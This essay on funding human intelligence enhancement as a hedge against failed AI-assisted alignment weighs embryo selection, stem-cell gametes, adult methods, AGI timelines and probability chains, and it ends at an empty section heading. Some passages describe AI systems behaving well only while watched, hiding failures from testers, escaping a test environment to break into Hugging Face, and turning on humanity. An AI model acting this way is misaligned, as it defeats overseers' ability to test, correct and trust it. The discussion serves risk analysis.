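# How much to spend on human intelligence enhancement as a hedge for AI safety

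## The decision a funder faces

Human intelligence enhancement, often called human intelligence amplification (HIA), is any technology that makes people substantially better at hard thinking. Some people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) want donors to fund it now, as insurance in case more direct ways of making advanced AI safe fail. The technologies would probably take decades to yield working scientists, so waiting until the need is clear would be too late, but donors who start today may be paying for something nobody will need.

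### The problem and the main plan for solving it

Engineers train a modern AI system on data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they find out what it does by testing it. Fortune (2026) defines alignment as ensuring that AI models follow human intentions and adhere to human values. Alignment is hardest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the whole range of human thinking at least as well as people can, and for the more capable systems that might follow. Testing may fail for such systems, because one that understands its testers could behave well while they watch. People who fear the worst expect a misaligned system of this kind to cause human extinction, or at least to permanently take control of the future from humanity.

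Many developers hope to have AI systems do much of the research on this problem, a plan known as AI-assisted alignment. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that one reason is that it could also work on alignment. Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether language models could help to align themselves. It later reported an experiment in which its model Claude found a remedy for each of ten known alignment failures. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the starting model and perfect performance, while human researchers closed 20%.

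That is a real result, but the problems were convenient ones because each of the ten failures came with a benchmark. The machine could try a remedy, check its score and try again. It is much less clear what could serve as the score when testing whether a system cleverer than its examiners is safe. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to carry this process through to the end safely, and that alignment may not progress as fast as capability.

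Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that using AI to solve alignment cannot work. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be clever enough to be dangerous. They also argue that people have no set of correct answers on which to train an AI for alignment work, and no way to check whether its solution is sound. If checking an alignment proposal is in fact much easier than inventing one, unenhanced people may be able to supervise machines that do the inventing, which would weaken the case for human enhancement as a fallback.

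### Making people smarter instead

Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer that smarter humans work on the problem. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they knew how to make gold or only felt that they did. They suggest that people somewhat smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting to succeed when they are going to fail. Such people would also have ordinary human brains and emotions, so their motives should be far easier to understand than an AI's.

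Two kinds of enhancement could produce such people. Germline enhancement, which some sources call reprogenetics, chooses or changes the genes of future children. Adult enhancement works on people already alive.

In embryo selection, parents using in vitro fertilisation have a laboratory read the DNA of several embryos, and they implant the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. In embryo editing, biologists change particular genetic variants in an embryo. Eggs and sperm grown from stem cells would let biologists repeat selection or editing many times in a dish before anyone conceives a child. Brain implants use electrodes to link a person's neurons to a computer, another brain, or distant parts of the same brain. Gene editing in adults would send editing molecules into brain cells to replace genetic variants with ones associated with higher intelligence.

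Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a persistent advocate of the germline routes, compares these and several other methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). His goal is to produce many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the human average, a level he puts at one person in a trillion. His preferred route relies on genetic scores. Existing scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, so a score's correlation with IQ is the square root of that, or about one third. A genome ten standard deviations above average on the score should therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

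Fifty points would be extraordinary but still less than half of his goal. The rest would have to come from gifted parents, better scores or luck. For gene editing in adults, his optimistic ceiling is two or three standard deviations, since many of the relevant genes act in childhood. He thinks implants would probably need more than a million connections to make a large difference, and current devices have fewer than ten thousand. He also labels the summary of his comparison a table of made-up numbers, and most figures in this field should be treated with similar caution.

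### Four outcomes

Suppose that a donor has to choose today whether to pay for enhancement, and cannot know whether AI-assisted alignment will work.

| | The donor funds enhancement early | The donor does not |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-assisted alignment works** | Wasted as insurance: the money could have gone to other safety work. Some medical benefit remains. | Nothing lost. The whole budget went to other work. |
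| **AI-assisted alignment fails or is unavailable** | Gained: enhanced people start on the problem some years sooner, if there is still time. | Lost: those years. Enhancement starts from wherever ordinary medicine has brought it. |

In the top left, the money is only partly wasted, because the same techniques would let parents lower their children's risk of disease. The loss in the bottom right is also partial, because fertility clinics, geneticists and stem cell laboratories are moving towards germline enhancement for their own reasons. A donor who stays away therefore delays the technology but doesn't prevent it.

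The bottom row covers several cases that need separating. AI-assisted alignment could fail and leave nobody to learn from it, if a developer trusts an unsafe system that its AI assistants have declared safe. The two cells are then equally bad, so the donor's choice makes no difference. Early funding matters only if people notice the failure in time, or if they never get to rely on AI assistance at all, perhaps because a treaty bans the models that would have done the research.

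A hedge world is a future in which AI-assisted alignment has failed or nobody can use it, catastrophe has not yet happened, and enough time remains for enhanced people to contribute. The name comes from finance, where a hedge is an investment that pays out when the main bet loses. Even in a hedge world, enhancement might not help, because enhanced people might also find alignment too hard, or unenhanced people might solve it first without AI.

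### Who argues for the hedge

Benson-Tilsen came to enhancement from alignment research. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, he spent seven years at MIRI before concluding that neither he nor anyone else alive was clever enough to solve the problem. He now works at the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes germline enhancement. In the 2024 overview he called enhancement the only way forward for humanity. In his *FAQ* (2026), which addresses the objection that AGI will arrive first, he makes the slightly milder claim that enhancement is among the best ways to reduce the risk.

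His central reason is that alignment lacks insight more than it lacks money. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) he adds that people may get only one attempt at aligning AGI. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody could learn from one that kills everyone, so people would have to get alignment right by thinking, and more brainpower should help with that.

His second argument is about how donors behave. Each donor compares two fields, correctly decides that one matters more, and gives everything to it. When enough donors do this, the other field gets almost nothing, even though some money there might have done more good than the last dollar given to the first. This seems right, but it shows only that a neglected field can deserve some money, not how much.

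Yudkowsky and MIRI think enhancement should accompany a pause, meaning an agreed or imposed halt or slowdown in the development of the most capable AI systems. MIRI announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that it would put policy ahead of research and press governments for an international halt. A footnote says that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability, and should first enhance people and then let them work it out. MIRI's governance team has since drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe.

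Such a treaty leaves open what is supposed to change while it holds. Benson-Tilsen asks in the *FAQ*, "We pause, and then what?" He compares a pause to bailing water out of a leaking boat, which is necessary but pointless unless someone mends the hull. On this view, enhancement is one of the few things that could turn the time gained by a pause into a lasting solution. Soares has also argued for enhancement on the grounds that regulators would struggle to judge when it had become safe to resume work on AI, whereas success in enhancing people would be easier to recognise and less dangerous to pursue.

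Enhancement in turn depends on a pause in AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares say it cannot run alongside an AI race, because even very gifted people would need years or decades on the problem. Their book *If Anyone Builds It* presents enhancement as the most promising of several options, but calls it very uncertain whether the plan would work. Benson-Tilsen relies less on a pause. When a reader of his *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026) asked whether he was counting on a pause or on AGI being further off than many people think, he said both. A donor who agrees with him will see more scenarios in which the hedge could work than one who agrees with Yudkowsky, because AGI might take a long time to arrive even without a pause.

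The advocates also differ about methods. MIRI's footnote gives uploading, copying a human brain into a computer, as an example of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen considers uploading very dangerous, because even a partial success could be a major advance towards AGI.

The third advocate, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is funding a 2026 grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), worth a few million dollars. The organisers justify the round by saying that enhancement offers "an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI", both economically and ecologically. This argument differs from MIRI's because it is about people's ability to keep up with machines, and the organisers do not mention alignment research.

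These endorsements are not fully independent. Benson-Tilsen is one of the recommenders for the SFF round, and the first reason he lists in *HIA and X-risk part 1* is that Yudkowsky believes it. They also rely on the premise that present-day humans are not clever enough, which even some of MIRI's readers dispute. One replied to the strategy update that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them from similar intellectual backgrounds, and that such a small effort is weak evidence about whether the problem is beyond us. The reader pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether until Einstein dropped the assumption that had misled them.

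A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) objected that enhancement would come too late, because an enhanced child born today would do no research for 20 to 25 years, and AGI may have arrived by then, for better or worse. Benson-Tilsen concedes that the germline routes are almost totally useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. But he doubts that anyone should be very confident that it will, and he argues that even if early AGI is highly probable, the chance of it arriving later is large enough for faster progress on enhancement to matter. He thinks switching to adult methods would not obviously save time unless somebody paid for a very large research programme. He also thinks a credible prospect of enhancement might slow work on AGI a little by weakening the motive for it.

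### What a funder has to estimate

To choose between the columns of the table, a donor needs the lead time, which is the number of years from the start of funding to the first useful work by enhanced people, and then the probability of a hedge world. That probability depends on the lead time, because a longer lead time means fewer futures leave enough time. A donor who combines an optimistic probability from one source with a realistic lead time from another will overrate the hedge.

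The decision also depends on the head start, which is how many years sooner enhanced people would contribute because of funding now, and on the value of each of those years. To illustrate with arbitrary round numbers, suppose that a hedge world has a 10% probability and that the head start lowers the risk of catastrophe in that world by 2 percentage points. The programme then lowers the overall risk by 0.2 percentage points.

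Side effects do not shrink in the same way, because they can occur whether or not a hedge world comes about. Enhancement might weaken the motive to build AGI by promising some of the same benefits, or it might produce more gifted people who build it. In the illustration, a side effect that raised the risk by 0.2 points across all futures would cancel the benefit.

The last quantity is cost, which for a donor concerned with AI risk means whatever the same money would have achieved in other safety work. Cost also depends on when the donor must commit the money, because a donor who can stop after a cheap first stage risks much less than one who must commit the whole sum at the start.

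## How long enhancement takes and what money can shorten

Germline enhancement takes four stages to produce a working scientist. Biologists must first develop a method strong enough to matter, then show that it is safe and get permission to use it. Parents must then have the children, and the children must grow up. Money can speed up the first two stages but can do very little about the last two, which together take at least 16 years. Adult enhancement skips the last two stages, but its methods are much less certain to work.

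### What embryo selection can do today

Companies already sell embryo screening for IQ and height as well as for disease, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). A child born from an embryo selected next year could be doing research in the 2040s. But the gain in intelligence from selection is small, and probably smaller than the genetic scores suggest.

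A polygenic score adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. Researchers usually test a score by how well it predicts differences between unrelated people. But children with high scores tend to have parents with high scores, who may also give them a more stimulating home, so part of the score's predictive power may come from the home. That part doesn't help parents choose among their own embryos, because every embryo would grow up in the same home. They need to know how well the score predicts differences between siblings.

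*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* tested this on fraternal twins from England and Wales by comparing the difference in two twins' scores with the difference in their abilities. Among unrelated adults, a score one standard deviation higher went with general cognitive ability 0.30 standard deviations higher. Within twin pairs the figure was 0.15, though the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.23. The method seems able to detect a real effect, since for adult height the figure within pairs was 87% of the figure for unrelated people.

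To illustrate what 0.15 means for a family, suppose that a couple has ten healthy embryos and implants the one with the highest score. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and siblings' scores vary about 0.71 times as much as strangers' scores do. There are 15 IQ points to a standard deviation, so the expected gain is:

1.54 × 0.71 × 0.15 × 15 ≈ 2.5 IQ points

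Using the figure for unrelated people would double the estimated gain from 2.5 points to 5. If 100,000 children of average parents each gained 2.5 points, about six would have an IQ above 160, instead of about three. The real gain may be somewhat larger, because noise in short ability tests hides part of the effect, but it would still be far too small for a programme that needs many exceptional people.

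By the same calculation, even the best of a thousand embryos would gain only about 5 points. To achieve a much larger gain, biologists would have to repeat the selection in a dish, using eggs and sperm grown from stem cells.

Even repeated selection may achieve less than its advocates hope. If half of the correlation behind Benson-Tilsen's 50-point estimate disappears within families, the estimate falls to 25. In the discussion under his *FAQ*, he says he would like parents to be able to have children with an average expected IQ of about 175, or 75 points above the mean. Better genetic scores could close part of the gap, and a donor could help pay for them, because they depend largely on linking more people's DNA to their results on good intelligence tests.

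Nobody knows whether the effects keep adding up so far outside the ordinary range. The twin study found no sign that prediction weakened for people with very high scores, but its highest scorers were still within the normal human range. Benson-Tilsen lists the effects of extreme scores among the open questions.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Without laboratory-made eggs and sperm, each round of selection would take a human generation. Making them is called in vitro gametogenesis. Biologists turn a blood or skin cell back into a stem cell that can become almost any tissue, and turn the stem cell into the precursor of an egg or sperm. The precursor then has to go through meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes from 46 to 23, and mature into a working egg or sperm.

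Biologists have done all of this in mice. According to *From Somatic Cells to Offspring*, a review of the technique's uses in farming and conservation, mice are the main species in which it has led to healthy offspring.

Biologists have gotten only partway with human cells. *Initiation of meiosis from human iPSCs under defined conditions* describes a way to start meiosis in human stem cells. According to the review *Female Reproductive System Assembloids in Health and Disease*, some experiments have gone further and produced egg-like cells with the coat that surrounds a real egg, but nobody has yet made a functional human egg or sperm from stem cells.

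In June 2026 the Californian company Conception announced that it had made the first immature human eggs from stem cells, inside small balls of tissue that imitate an ovary. This is the company's own claim, and its chief executive said that clinical trials were still a long way off. When a woman asked him whether to put off freezing more of her eggs, he replied that freezing was probably still a good idea, as Raj (2026) reports in *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells*.

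Sperm have been no easier to make. According to the review *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species*, nobody has got past the spermatid, the immature cell that later grows a tail, in the laboratory with any species except the mouse. A team at the University of Pennsylvania grew human and macaque cells inside live mice, where some began meiosis but none matured fully, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. Some people claim to have got further with human sperm, but Delange (2026), in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, reports that scientific and safety problems remain.

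A team in Oregon tried a shortcut. It replaced the nucleus of a human egg with that of a skin cell, then made the egg discard half of the skin cell's chromosomes. After fertilisation, about ten of these eggs grew for several days, long enough in theory for a clinic to implant them, but the embryos had numerous abnormalities. Paula Amato, one of the researchers, said infertile patients would have to wait at least ten years to benefit, according to Observador's *Cientistas avançam no tratamento da infertilidade criando óvulos artificiais* (2025). Each attempt also uses up a human egg, so the shortcut could not easily supply the large numbers of eggs that repeated selection needs.

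A mature egg or sperm can still be unhealthy. Its DNA must carry the right chemical marks, which control which genes are active in the embryo. Benson-Tilsen points to pet cloning, where the marks are often wrong. Especially in the early days, cloners made hundreds of embryos to get one or a few healthy animals, and many of the others that survived to birth had severe defects or soon died. Cells kept in a dish also accumulate genetic damage, which is a bigger problem for methods that keep them there through several rounds of selection.

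Amato's minimum of ten years would put the first patients in late 2035. Her estimate was for giving infertile people a child, which is easier than several rounds of selection followed by a healthy birth.

### Editing many genes

Editing could in principle replace repeated selection, but current work is much smaller in scale. The New York startup Origin Genomics is testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos with inherited diseases, according to NPR. Newer methods are more accurate than the one the Chinese scientist He Jiankui used to create the first gene-edited babies, announced in 2018. Even so, most scientists think it is too early to make babies from edited embryos, and some think it may never be safe.

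Origin wants to correct single mutations that cause disease. But intelligence depends on a very large number of variants, so a big increase would probably take hundreds of edits, and the errors would accumulate. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing serious damage, an embryo with 100 edits would escape damage only 37% of the time.

Biologists could avoid much of this by editing stem cells in a dish, reading their DNA after each step and keeping only the undamaged ones. But they would then have to turn those cells into healthy eggs or sperm, which nobody can yet do with human cells. Large-scale editing and repeated selection therefore depend on much the same breakthrough.

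### Safety tests and legal permission

Biologists will need to show that children from laboratory-made eggs or sperm are healthy, and preferably that they can have healthy children themselves. *From Somatic Cells to Offspring* lists producing healthy, fertile offspring among the main challenges for animal work. Fertility is slow to check because the offspring have to reach breeding age, which takes about four years in macaques. Following them to a second generation would take about five.

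Benson-Tilsen argues that geneticists can measure the effects of germline enhancement without first making an enhanced child and waiting to see how intelligent it becomes, because billions of people already carry the relevant variants. This works for combinations of genes similar to those that people already have. If a genome were far outside the ordinary range, geneticists would have to learn its effects from the first children who had it.

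Results would come in slowly. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) followed 10,000 British children and found that genetic scores for adult ability predicted almost nothing in infancy but accounted for 12% of the variation in ability by early adulthood. A regulator who cared only about health might allow wider use after a few years, but one who wanted proof of the effect on intelligence might wait two decades.

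The law could add more delay. US law forbids making babies from edited embryos, and Congress does not let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consider such experiments. A reader of the *FAQ* also cited a call by professional societies for a ten-year moratorium on altering the germline to raise intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that the laws mainly concern editing, while he is most interested in selection. He accepts that governments might extend the bans to selection, but expects opposition to weaken as people see the technology prevent disease. He notes that in vitro fertilisation (IVF) also faced a strong stigma at first.

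This seems plausible for disease, but people who accept germline methods for preventing cancer may not accept them for raising IQ. In a 2020 Pew survey that Benson-Tilsen cites, people in many countries supported changing a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease, but most said that doing so to increase intelligence was a misuse of technology.

### Growing up

Conception and birth take about a year when everything goes well, but allowing two years for some families is sensible. One couple told NPR that after rounds of IVF they had a single healthy embryo, and then lost the pregnancy.

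Benson-Tilsen estimates that waiting for enhanced children to grow up adds at least 15 or 20 years. The commenter who objected that enhancement would come too late expected no useful research before age 20 to 25. Planning on the later ages is safer because, although a few prodigies might contribute at 15, even very clever people have to learn a field before they can advance it. Another reader of the *FAQ* argued that enhanced people would still need to study alignment for years, and that nobody can shorten that time.

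The table adds the four stages together, starting in 2027. It is an illustration, and several of its figures are assumptions.

| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 4 years | 8 years | 15 years | Assumptions; with testing, the fast case matches Amato's minimum |
| Safety testing and permission | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years | Two generations of macaques at the fast end, a ten-year moratorium at the slow end |
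| Conception and birth | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | Length of pregnancy, plus failed attempts in the slow case |
| Growing up | 15 years | 20 years | 25 years | Benson-Tilsen and the commenter |
| **Total** | **25 years** | **36 years** | **52 years** | |
| **First useful work** | **2052** | **2063** | **2079** | |

The dates in the fast column hold only if almost everything goes right. Parents would conceive the first strongly enhanced children in 2036, only months after the earliest date Amato gave for ordinary infertility treatment. The outcome could also be worse than the slow column, because the research could fail or governments could refuse permission indefinitely. Some stages could overlap, since biologists can begin animal tests before they have perfected the human method.

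Weaker forms of enhancement would arrive sooner. Benson-Tilsen says clinics have offered genetic scoring of embryos for about five years, so the first children selected this way will turn 20 in the early 2040s. But there are probably few of them, and the gains were small.

### Adult enhancement

Adult enhancement avoids the wait for children to grow up, which makes it appealing to anyone who expects AGI soon. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably leave his own field for an adult enhancement project the size of the Manhattan Project, but without one he doubts that the adult methods are faster.

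His main reason is that nobody knows what to change. Geneticists can compare the genes of millions of people, but no similar dataset links changes in adult brains to higher intelligence. A researcher who tried something on a volunteer might wait a year for a single result. Even that result would be hard to interpret, since people score better on intelligence tests with practice, and the volunteer might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking. Animals are useful for checking safety but not for measuring gains, because no good test of animal intelligence carries over to people.

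Adult brains are also harder to alter. They have lost many of their childhood connections, grow new ones less readily, and no longer correct small disturbances the way a child's developing brain does. The skull is another obstacle, and the blood-brain barrier beneath it keeps most large molecules in the blood from reaching brain cells.

Each adult method runs into these problems differently. Brain implants need many more electrodes, and Benson-Tilsen thinks each tenfold increase could take several years of research. Going from fewer than ten thousand connections to more than a million requires at least two such increases. If each takes four years, it will be at least eight years before anyone can test whether a million connections make a person cleverer. Gene editing in the brain lacks a good way to deliver the editing molecules. In *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification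 projects I’d like to see*, he also considers returning brain cells to a more childlike state so that they form connections more easily. He thinks irreversible developmental changes may be an obstacle, and that altering cells on a large scale could damage existing mental structures and cause mental illness.

All of this comes from a committed advocate of the germline route, who admits he could easily be wrong. His critics point out that adults, unlike future children, can consent to an experiment, which makes adult trials easier to defend politically and legally. Adult trials also produce results much sooner. One reader of the *FAQ* recalled that Yudkowsky favours gene therapy on adult volunteers willing to risk their lives, because babies take too long to grow up.

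Another advantage of adult enhancement is that the volunteers could be people who already work on alignment. They would need time to recover and learn to use their new abilities, but they would not need a basic education first.

An equally rough timeline for adults might look like this. Benson-Tilsen says only that development would take decades, so the individual figures are assumptions.

| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
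|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| Safety testing and permission | 4 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Recovery and learning | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| **Total** | **15 years** | **29 years** | **43 years** |
| **First useful work** | **2042** | **2056** | **2070** |

Even if adult enhancement took 20 years of research, it would arrive seven years before the germline method in the middle case. So even if Benson-Tilsen is right that adult methods would take decades, they would not necessarily be slower, because germline methods would take decades too. The better argument for his preference for germline methods is that adult enhancement may never work well, so a donor choosing between the two is weighing an earlier date against a higher chance of success. He knows of no adult method feasible in the near term that there is strong reason to expect to succeed,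 and his optimistic ceiling for adult gene editing is two or three standard deviations.

### What money can shorten

For germline enhancement, money probably helps most with the research. Separate laboratories could work at the same time on maturing eggs, correcting the chemical marks on DNA and sorting chromosomes. Benson-Tilsen says these experiments give results much faster than tests of adult intelligence do, and that biologists can do most of them on animals.

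Extra money shortens the lead time only if it goes to the step that is holding up the others. A better genetic score would increase each child's expected gain, but it would not bring the first birth forward if biologists still could not make a healthy egg.

Donors can shorten the wait for test results by funding tests early. A laboratory could begin following monkeys while other researchers are still improving the human technique. It could also follow several groups at once, although the monkeys would not mature any faster. Benson-Tilsen is trying to organise independent checks of the scores that companies sell, and donors could pay for those too.

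Money can do less to speed up legal permission, and spending in a hurry could backfire. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, told NPR he worries Origin is moving too fast and might make a mistake that sets back the whole field.

Nothing on this list shortens pregnancy or childhood. In the middle timeline, research and testing take 15 of the 36 years. If a very large programme halved that time, enhanced people would start contributing seven or eight years sooner, in about 2055. If research and testing took no time at all, they would start in 2048, or in 2043 if they could do useful work at 15. No amount of money spent from 2027 onwards could produce strongly enhanced scientists by the germline route before 2043.

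Money could in principle shorten nearly all of the timeline for adult enhancement. Benson-Tilsen expects adult research to be slow partly because there is little market for it, which leaves too little money to run many exploratory experiments in parallel. A large enough donor could fund those experiments, so his comparison between the two routes may not hold at every budget.

### If AI does the biology

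If AI speeds up biology as much as many people expect, the research stage might shrink without help from donors. There is already some sign of this at Origin, which is testing gene editors designed with AI's help, although its researchers still have to put each editor into living cells and wait to see what it does.

An AI system might choose better experiments, so that biologists need fewer of them, but it could not make cells divide or monkeys grow up faster. Suppose that half of the eight years of research in the middle germline timeline is thinking and design, and that AI eliminates this half. The total would fall from 36 years to 32. Even if AI finished all of the research on the first day, the total would still be 28 years, because testing, birth and childhood would remain, and the first useful work would come in 2055.

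Adult enhancement would, in theory, gain much more. If AI cut research time by three quarters on both routes, the middle date for adult enhancement would move from 2056 to 2041, and the date for germline enhancement from 2063 to 2057. Someone who expects AI to transform biology soon therefore has a reason to prefer the adult route. That reason is weaker if Benson-Tilsen is right that adult research consists mostly of long experiments on people, since AI could reduce the number of experiments but not the length of each one.

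People might be able to rely on AI for biology even if they can't rely on it for alignment, because biologists can check whether an egg has the right number of chromosomes or a mouse is healthy, while alignment researchers may have no comparable check. Timing is a bigger problem, because AI that can do most of a biologist's job may not arrive long before AGI. A pause strict enough to prevent AGI might also restrict the systems that would have done the biology.

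If AI makes biological research cheap within a decade, much of the research that donors pay for today will have saved little time. Monkey colonies, long-term studies of children and changes in the law would keep more of their value, because they take years no matter how clever the researchers are.

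## How likely a world is in which enhancement helps

Strongly enhanced people are unlikely to start useful work before the 2050s or 2060s. On middling assumptions, the probability of a hedge world that lasts until then is about 3%. The probability that it lasts and the enhanced people then succeed where everyone else has not is a little under 1%. Optimistic assumptions raise that last figure to about 12%, and pessimistic ones lower it to nearly zero. These calculations are illustrative, and several inputs are guesses.

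### The chain of conditions

The probability that enhancement helps is the product of three others:

P(helps) = P(failure) × P(time, given failure) × P(difference, given failure and time)

A hedge world is one in which AI systems fail to do the safety research and there is enough time for enhancement to help. AI systems that are still too weak to do the research count as failing. Enhancement makes a difference if enhanced people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

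Multiplying separate estimates of the chance that AI-assisted alignment fails and the chance that there is enough time for enhancement can give a badly wrong answer, because fast AI progress makes failure more likely and also leaves less time. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, AI-assisted alignment has an 80% chance of failing, and there is a 10% chance of enough time. With slow progress, the chances are 30% and 70%. The chance of a hedge world is then 4% from fast progress plus 10.5% from slow progress, or 14.5% in all. Multiplying the average chance of failure (55%) by the average chance of enough time (40%) gives 22%, which is too high because most of the failures happen in futures with little time.

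A pause has the opposite effect. A treaty that banned the most capable models would allow more time and also stop researchers from using those models for alignment. Someone who multiplied the averages would then underrate the hedge.

It is safer to estimate the probability that enhancement helps within each of a few distinct futures, then add up the results. Two kinds of future leave enough time for enhancement, those in which AGI is decades away and those in which governments hold it back.

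### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because forecasters are often predicting different things. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, according to Semafor. He gave the end of 2028 as his median date for AI systems taking over all AI research and development in an interview titled *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). *AI 2040*, a scenario his group released in July 2026, is about superintelligence, a later milestone at which AI is far more capable than any human. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing to stop it.

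In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen defines AGI differently again, as a system that changes the world the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out and then using the results to make powerful artefacts. He expects that such a system could take over the world soon after someone builds it. He and Kokotajlo could therefore agree that machines will soon do most of the work at AI companies and still disagree about when AGI will come.

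The date that matters to a donor is when people can no longer correct a mistake, which could be well after AI research is automated. One reader of the *FAQ* expects AI systems in 2031 to be able to build their own successors. He thinks they would still learn slowly, because each round of learning would require training a new model, and that rapid self-improvement might take many more years. Benson-Tilsen called this scenario plausible but a strange middle ground. If the reader is right, enhanced people might have more time to help than an early AGI date suggests. But people would also have many years to use capable AI for alignment, so they might not need the enhanced people.

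Kokotajlo relies partly on a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The length of the coding tasks that AI can complete alone has grown exponentially for years. He thinks the growth may now be even faster than exponential, but this is hard to tell because today's systems have outgrown METR's tests. He also extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which seems weaker evidence because he does not expect Anthropic's recent growth to continue.

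Benson-Tilsen objects to great confidence that AGI is near, such as a probability above 80% that it will arrive within 15 years, though he doesn't claim that it is far away. He argues that nobody should expect an invention at a particular time without strong evidence that researchers already have most of the ideas they need. He thinks the rapid improvement of AI is poor evidence of this, because today's systems got most of their abilities by copying human work. They are good at tasks for which people have left plenty of examples, but they need far more examples than a person does to learn something new, and he thinks they are worse at inventing useful concepts.

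He is similarly unimpressed by the use of AI in AI research. Writing code faster helps only if coding is what slows the research down, and he doubts that AI will speed up the most important research tenfold or more.

Kokotajlo agrees that the need for so much data is the most plausible remaining obstacle. But he thinks it matters less for AI research than for other work, because AI companies can generate huge amounts of data about their own experiments. He also points out that people have often predicted that current methods were about to stall, and researchers overcame each supposed barrier within a couple of years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a system that learns inefficiently can still discover a more efficient way to learn.

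Recent AI progress poses a problem for Benson-Tilsen's view. Another reader of the *FAQ* complained that his main arguments dated from 2023 and 2025. Since then, the reader pointed out, companies had trained models to reason through hard problems step by step and built agents that could carry out long tasks, and some of the newest systems had proved new theorems and found new ways to break into computers. Benson-Tilsen answered that he had never expressed much doubt that current AI research would produce such things. That may be true, but his view is then hard to test, because he can attribute each new ability to human examples or to the computer's speed.

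Even if he is right, a donor should not read too much into his 80%. It implies at least a 20% chance that AGI comes after 2041, but the fast germline timeline does not produce working scientists until 2052. The *FAQ* uses a 10% and a 5% chance of AGI arriving each year as illustrations. At 10% a year, the chance of AGI within 15 years would be 79%, almost exactly the level of confidence he objects to. The chance of reaching 2052 without AGI would be 7%, and the chance of reaching 2063 without it would be 2%. At 5% a year, the chances of reaching those two dates without AGI would be 28% and 16%.

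Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI may understate the chance that it is still absent decades from now. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and finds in 2040 that it hasn't come would have good reason to think current methods lack something important, and to lower the yearly chance from then on. A person could share Kokotajlo's median, which is much earlier than either illustration implies, and still give a few per cent to a world without AGI in 2060.

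Probability alone does not settle where to spend money. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* thinks most people should still concentrate on early AGI, because fewer people are working on it than should be, the near future is easier to plan for, and the danger is greater. Benson-Tilsen thinks that if AGI is five years away, there may be little anyone can do unless alignment is easy.

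### Whether AI can do the alignment research

The most encouraging evidence is still Anthropic's experiment with known alignment failures. But Claude had a score to work towards in that experiment. The failures that worry Kokotajlo most would not produce a bad score, because a clever enough system might hide them until it no longer had to.

He therefore thinks a few months of AI-assisted research would not be enough. Developers would probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and might have to restart some training with a different design. Safety measures could also slow down each new model. A company in a close race might not accept these delays.

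With more time he is fairly hopeful. He imagines about a billion AI researchers, each as capable as a human expert but thinking a hundred times faster. He thinks they might plausibly solve alignment in a few years if they were honest. Developers would first have to make them honest, or at least control them well enough to use their work. That would mean having independently trained systems watch one another and hiring people to attack the defences. He doubts that human researchers without AI would solve alignment even in a decade.

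Overall, he thinks people will not solve the problem in time. He thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on humanity under current conditions.

AI might also solve the technical problem and still give bad advice about what to do with the result. A reader of *AI 2040* pointed out that the scenario has superintelligent systems settle hard philosophical questions, such as what counts as torture, but doesn't explain how they became good at philosophy. One of its authors agreed that getting AI to be good at philosophy could be very difficult and might not happen by default. Philosophy is one area where enhanced people might contribute even if machines could do most of the other research.

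If AI-assisted alignment fails, enhancement can help only if people notice the failure and survive it. Enhancement may therefore be a poor hedge even if Kokotajlo is right that AI-assisted alignment would probably fail in a race.

Some failures will be visible. In July 2026, OpenAI systems escaped from a closed test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo says the incident combined abilities that researchers had previously seen separately. It is evidence that AI systems are already hard to control, which makes AI-assisted alignment look riskier. But people found out about it, and more such incidents could persuade governments to act before a worse one. This effect on governments may matter more for the value of enhancement.

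### How likely a long pause is

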